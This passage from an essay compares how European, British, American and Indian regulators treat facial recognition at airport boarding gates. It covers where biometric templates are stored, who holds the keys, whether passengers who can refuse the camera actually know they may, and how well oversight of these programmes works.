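The Board relied on the GDPR's rules on security and on data protection by design, which means building privacy into a system from the start. A single breach can expose everyone who enrolled if the airport or airline can unlock every template. When passengers hold the keys on their own phones, a thief who copies the database cannot use a record without that passenger's phone. Passenger-held keys also prevent the operator from searching the whole database for a face.

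In the airport-controlled design, the operator would typically delete templates within about 48 hours, once the flight had left. The Board did not think this made up for central control. I find that conclusion

 strict but defensible, since a gallery of one flight's passengers is a small target on any given day, while the system that refills it every day is a permanent one.

EU law does not uniformly require airlines or airports to check the name on a boarding pass against an identity document, and practice varies between countries. The Board also said that where no such check is required, operators should not introduce a biometric one. Otherwise, a face gate on a domestic flight might identify passengers whose identity nobody would have checked before.

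The American system would fail these standards because CBP holds both the face galleries and the encryption keys. Heathrow's 2019 plan might also fail them, since the airport's system would have kept the bag-drop template until boarding, though the EDPB's opinion does not bind Britain. The ICO mainly considered whether passengers had consented, while the EDPB considered who could access their biometric data.

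National regulators in the EU are expected to follow such opinions, and Italy's did so in September 2025. It ordered SEA, the company that runs Milan's Linate airport, to halt FaceBoarding, a voluntary scheme that had been open to all passengers since May 2024. SEA stored the templates centrally, without giving passengers sole control of them, and passengers' consent could not make that storage lawful.

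### The Spanish fine and the new Spanish guide

In November 2025 Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, fined the airport operator Aena just over €10 million for its face-matching programme at eight airports. Aena had not carried out a proper impact assessment, in which an operator must show, before it starts, that a risky use of data is necessary and proportionate. The AEPD also suspended the processing until Aena produced a valid assessment. Aena said that no data had leaked and that it would appeal.

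Fining an operator for inadequate paperwork seems reasonable even when nobody's data leaked, because the assessment is where the operator has to explain why it needs one-to-many matching when one-to-one would do. If it waits until after launch, it has already bought the cameras. The fine was also modest, at less than 0.2 percent of Aena's 2024 revenue of about €5.8 billion. The legal maximum for this kind of breach is 2 percent.

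On 3 December 2026 the regulator published a new guide to biometric access control. AEPD (2026) distinguishes one-to-one from one-to-many matching and starts from the position that biometric systems do not all carry the same risk. The change that matters most for boarding gates, set out in El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), is that a biometric system is no longer considered unnecessary just because a card or code exists. The operator must check, and document, whether a less intrusive method would work equally well.

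The new test is more favourable to airports than the regulator's 2023 guide, which treated the availability of other methods as a serious obstacle. Every airport has another method, because attendants can look at passports. Under the new test, an operator could argue with good evidence that attendants accept too many lookalikes. Showing that it needed a central database would be harder, because a template on the passenger's phone catches the same impostors.

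The guide confirms that explicit consent can work if people choose freely, which depends especially on their having a real, though not necessarily identical, alternative. In some sectors consent will not be enough, and the AEPD wants legislators to write specific permissions.

### Identity matching under the AI Act

The AI Act restricts boarding gates much less than the GDPR does. It classes as high-risk "remote biometric identification" systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by searching a database. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. A gate that compares a passenger with the template on their phone plainly performs verification.

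A one-to-many gate is harder to classify. It searches a database, but the passenger is actively involved, walking up and looking into the camera. Most voluntary gates would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category, while a camera that identified passengers in a terminal crowd would fall within it. The Act's ban on live remote identification in public places covers only use by police and other law enforcement. So the design that the EDPB rejected can be unlawful under the GDPR but almost unregulated under the AI Act.

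None of this applies to the Entry/Exit System, which the EU began introducing in October 2025. Border officers use it to record the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. EU law makes it compulsory, so consent is irrelevant. Qué!'s *Caos en las fronteras de Europa por el EES* (2026) reports that delays at those borders have led to court cases. The cases concern passport control, and a traveller who has passed through the system can still board with a paper pass.

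### The United States: who may refuse

The 2025 US rule covers departing foreign travellers of any age, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues final rule to collect biometric information from noncitizens*. Diplomats and most Canadian visitors are no longer exempt from being photographed, though they are still exempt from fingerprinting. A foreign traveller who refuses may be breaking the terms of their stay, which could count against them on a later visit.

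US citizens may decline the photograph but not the identity check, because immigration law lets officers inspect anyone crossing the border. US Customs and Border Protection says it has no plans "at this time" to make the photograph compulsory for citizens. It had considered doing so because running two processes at one gate is awkward.

Some commenters argued that the rule violates the right to privacy in international human rights treaties. The US government replied that the Privacy Act and its own policies already protect that right. But the Act mainly protects citizens and permanent residents, so most of the people who must accept the camera have the weakest rights under it.

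State and local laws offer little help, because the government holds that the federal programme overrides them wherever they conflict. Airlines asked for legal protection against claims of discrimination or breach of privacy, but the government refused to give a blanket guarantee. An airline that runs the cameras may therefore have to defend itself in court over a system whose matching software it did not choose.

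### Does a low opt-out rate show consent?

During the 11-day timing study of 2021, CBP found that 0.28 percent of travellers declined the camera. Its earlier figure of 0.18 percent came from two days at one airport in 2019, when about 23 of the 13,000 travellers it observed declined. On arrival, where an officer is present, the rate among citizens is about 0.13 percent.

CBP gives the 0.28 percent opt-out rate as a share of "outbound travelers" but applies it to citizens. If the count included foreigners, who may not opt out, the rate among citizens would be higher. With equal numbers of citizens and foreigners, it would be 0.56 percent. At either rate, nearly all travelers have their photo taken.

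That would be good evidence of consent if passengers knew they could refuse. The share who decline is roughly:

Opt-out rate = share who know they may refuse × share of those who do refuse

CBP did not report how many passengers in its study knew they could refuse, so the 0.28 percent refusal rate does not show how many minded. The rate would mean that hardly anyone minded if every citizen knew, but that 14 percent of informed citizens refused if only 2 percent knew.

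There is good reason to think many did not. GAO's 2020 audit found some gate signs missing and others out of date. CBP acknowledges in the 2025 rule that notices have been inadequate in some places. CBP says it audits the signs periodically but gives no results. Passengers can also ask a CBP officer for a leaflet that explains how to opt out, but officers are not usually at the gate.

CBP trains its officers to respect refusals and sends reminders to its field offices, but the person who hears the refusal at a departure gate is normally an airline attendant with a queue to clear.

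Travellers' accounts suggest that refusing a face scan can be awkward. In 2019 Allie Funk, a researcher at the campaign group Freedom House, described in *Wired* how she opted out on a Delta flight from Detroit. She had to leave the queue, speak to staff at a desk, queue again and then ask for a passport check. Other citizens have told CBP that staff sent them for extra inspection or said they could not board. CBP reports these as allegations and does not count them. People who had no trouble rarely write about it, so these accounts cannot show how common such treatment is.

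A passenger who knows all this may still look into the camera, because it is easier or because the government already has their passport photograph. That choice is reasonable and probably common. Broad acceptance could explain the low opt-out rate, but so could most passengers thinking the camera was compulsory. Participation depends heavily on the default. A trade publication expected only a minority of each flight to join British Airways' Malaga trial, which required passengers to enrol in advance.

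### Who watches the American programme

The public had two 30-day periods to comment on the rule, and most of the 320 comments opposed it. The government adopted it without substantive changes. GAO, Congress's auditor, then reviewed the rule, but its report, *Department of Homeland Security, U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2025), covers only whether the department followed the required procedural steps, such as preparing a cost analysis, and does not assess privacy.

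CBP names many other bodies that oversee its use of face matching, and several have lost much of their capacity. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, opened a review of face matching in aviation in 2019, and CBP gave it a tour in Atlanta in January 2020. In January 2025 the White House removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without the quorum it needs to act. The rule, published nine months later, still listed the review as ongoing.

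In March 2025 the department cut most of the staff of its civil rights office. It has not created the biometrics oversight council that an advisory panel recommended in 2020.

Outside audits have been the most effective checks. CBP made its plan for inspecting airlines after GAO criticised it, and the department's inspector general documented the Perceptics breach in detail. CBP also monitors accuracy itself. Its system must correctly accept at least 97 percent of the travellers it covers and wrongly accept no more than 0.1 percent. Airlines and airports get weekly performance reports, which CBP also uses to encourage greater use of the system. Because CBP promotes the technology it monitors, someone else needs to check its figures.

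Two bills in Congress would restrict the government's use of face recognition. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would limit face matching at TSA security checkpoints but not at boarding gates. It stalled that summer after travel industry groups objected. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Democrats introduced in February 2026, would bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition, which would seem to end the current boarding system. It has little chance of passing while Republicans control Congress.

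### India's voluntary scheme

Digi Yatra began at three Indian airports in December 2022 and lets domestic passengers use facial recognition to enter the terminal, clear security and board. Passengers enrol on a phone app with a government identity record and a selfie, and the app stores the resulting credential on the phone. Before a flight, passengers send the credential to the departure airport, which is supposed to delete its copy within 24 hours of take-off.

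The design looks like the one the EDPB preferred, but the airport holds a usable copy of the passenger's biometric data during the journey. For those hours, it resembles the airport-controlled database that the EDPB rejected. Storing the data on the passenger's phone protects them fully only if the operator never needs its own copy.

Digi Yatra is voluntary, and passengers can use an ordinary queue instead. But in early 2024 some complained that airport staff had photographed and enrolled them without explaining what the picture was for. As with the American opt-out, passengers' choice depended on what staff told them at the entrance.

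A non-profit company owned mostly by private airports runs the scheme, so citizens find it harder to demand records from it than from a government department. India passed a data protection law in 2023, but the government's November 2025 rules gave organisations until May 2027 to meet the law's main duties on consent. The scheme has therefore grown for four years without any regulator being able to enforce its promises under that law.

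### What each system checks in practice

| System | Who may refuse | What the authorities examine | What has happened to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | International passengers | The form of consent, when an operator asks for advice | BAA dropped fingerprints; Heathrow kept the "yes" button |
| EU | All passengers | Where templates are, who holds the key, and the impact assessment | Italy halted Linate's scheme; Spain fined Aena |
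| United States | Citizens only | Whether partners delete photographs, and match rates | CBP's 14 assessments found no breach of the retention rules |
| India | All passengers | Little until the main duties apply | Complaints about enrolment without consent |

The European approach protects passengers best, because a template that only the passenger can unlock stays safe even if they never read a sign. Its weakness is that enforcement can come late, as at Linate, where the scheme was open for about 16 months before the regulator stopped it. The American audits help find stored photographs, but they do not test whether citizens had a real choice.

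An observer standing beyond the gate could easily ask passengers whether they had known they could decline the biometric scan. The people who timed boarding for CBP in 2021 could have done this.
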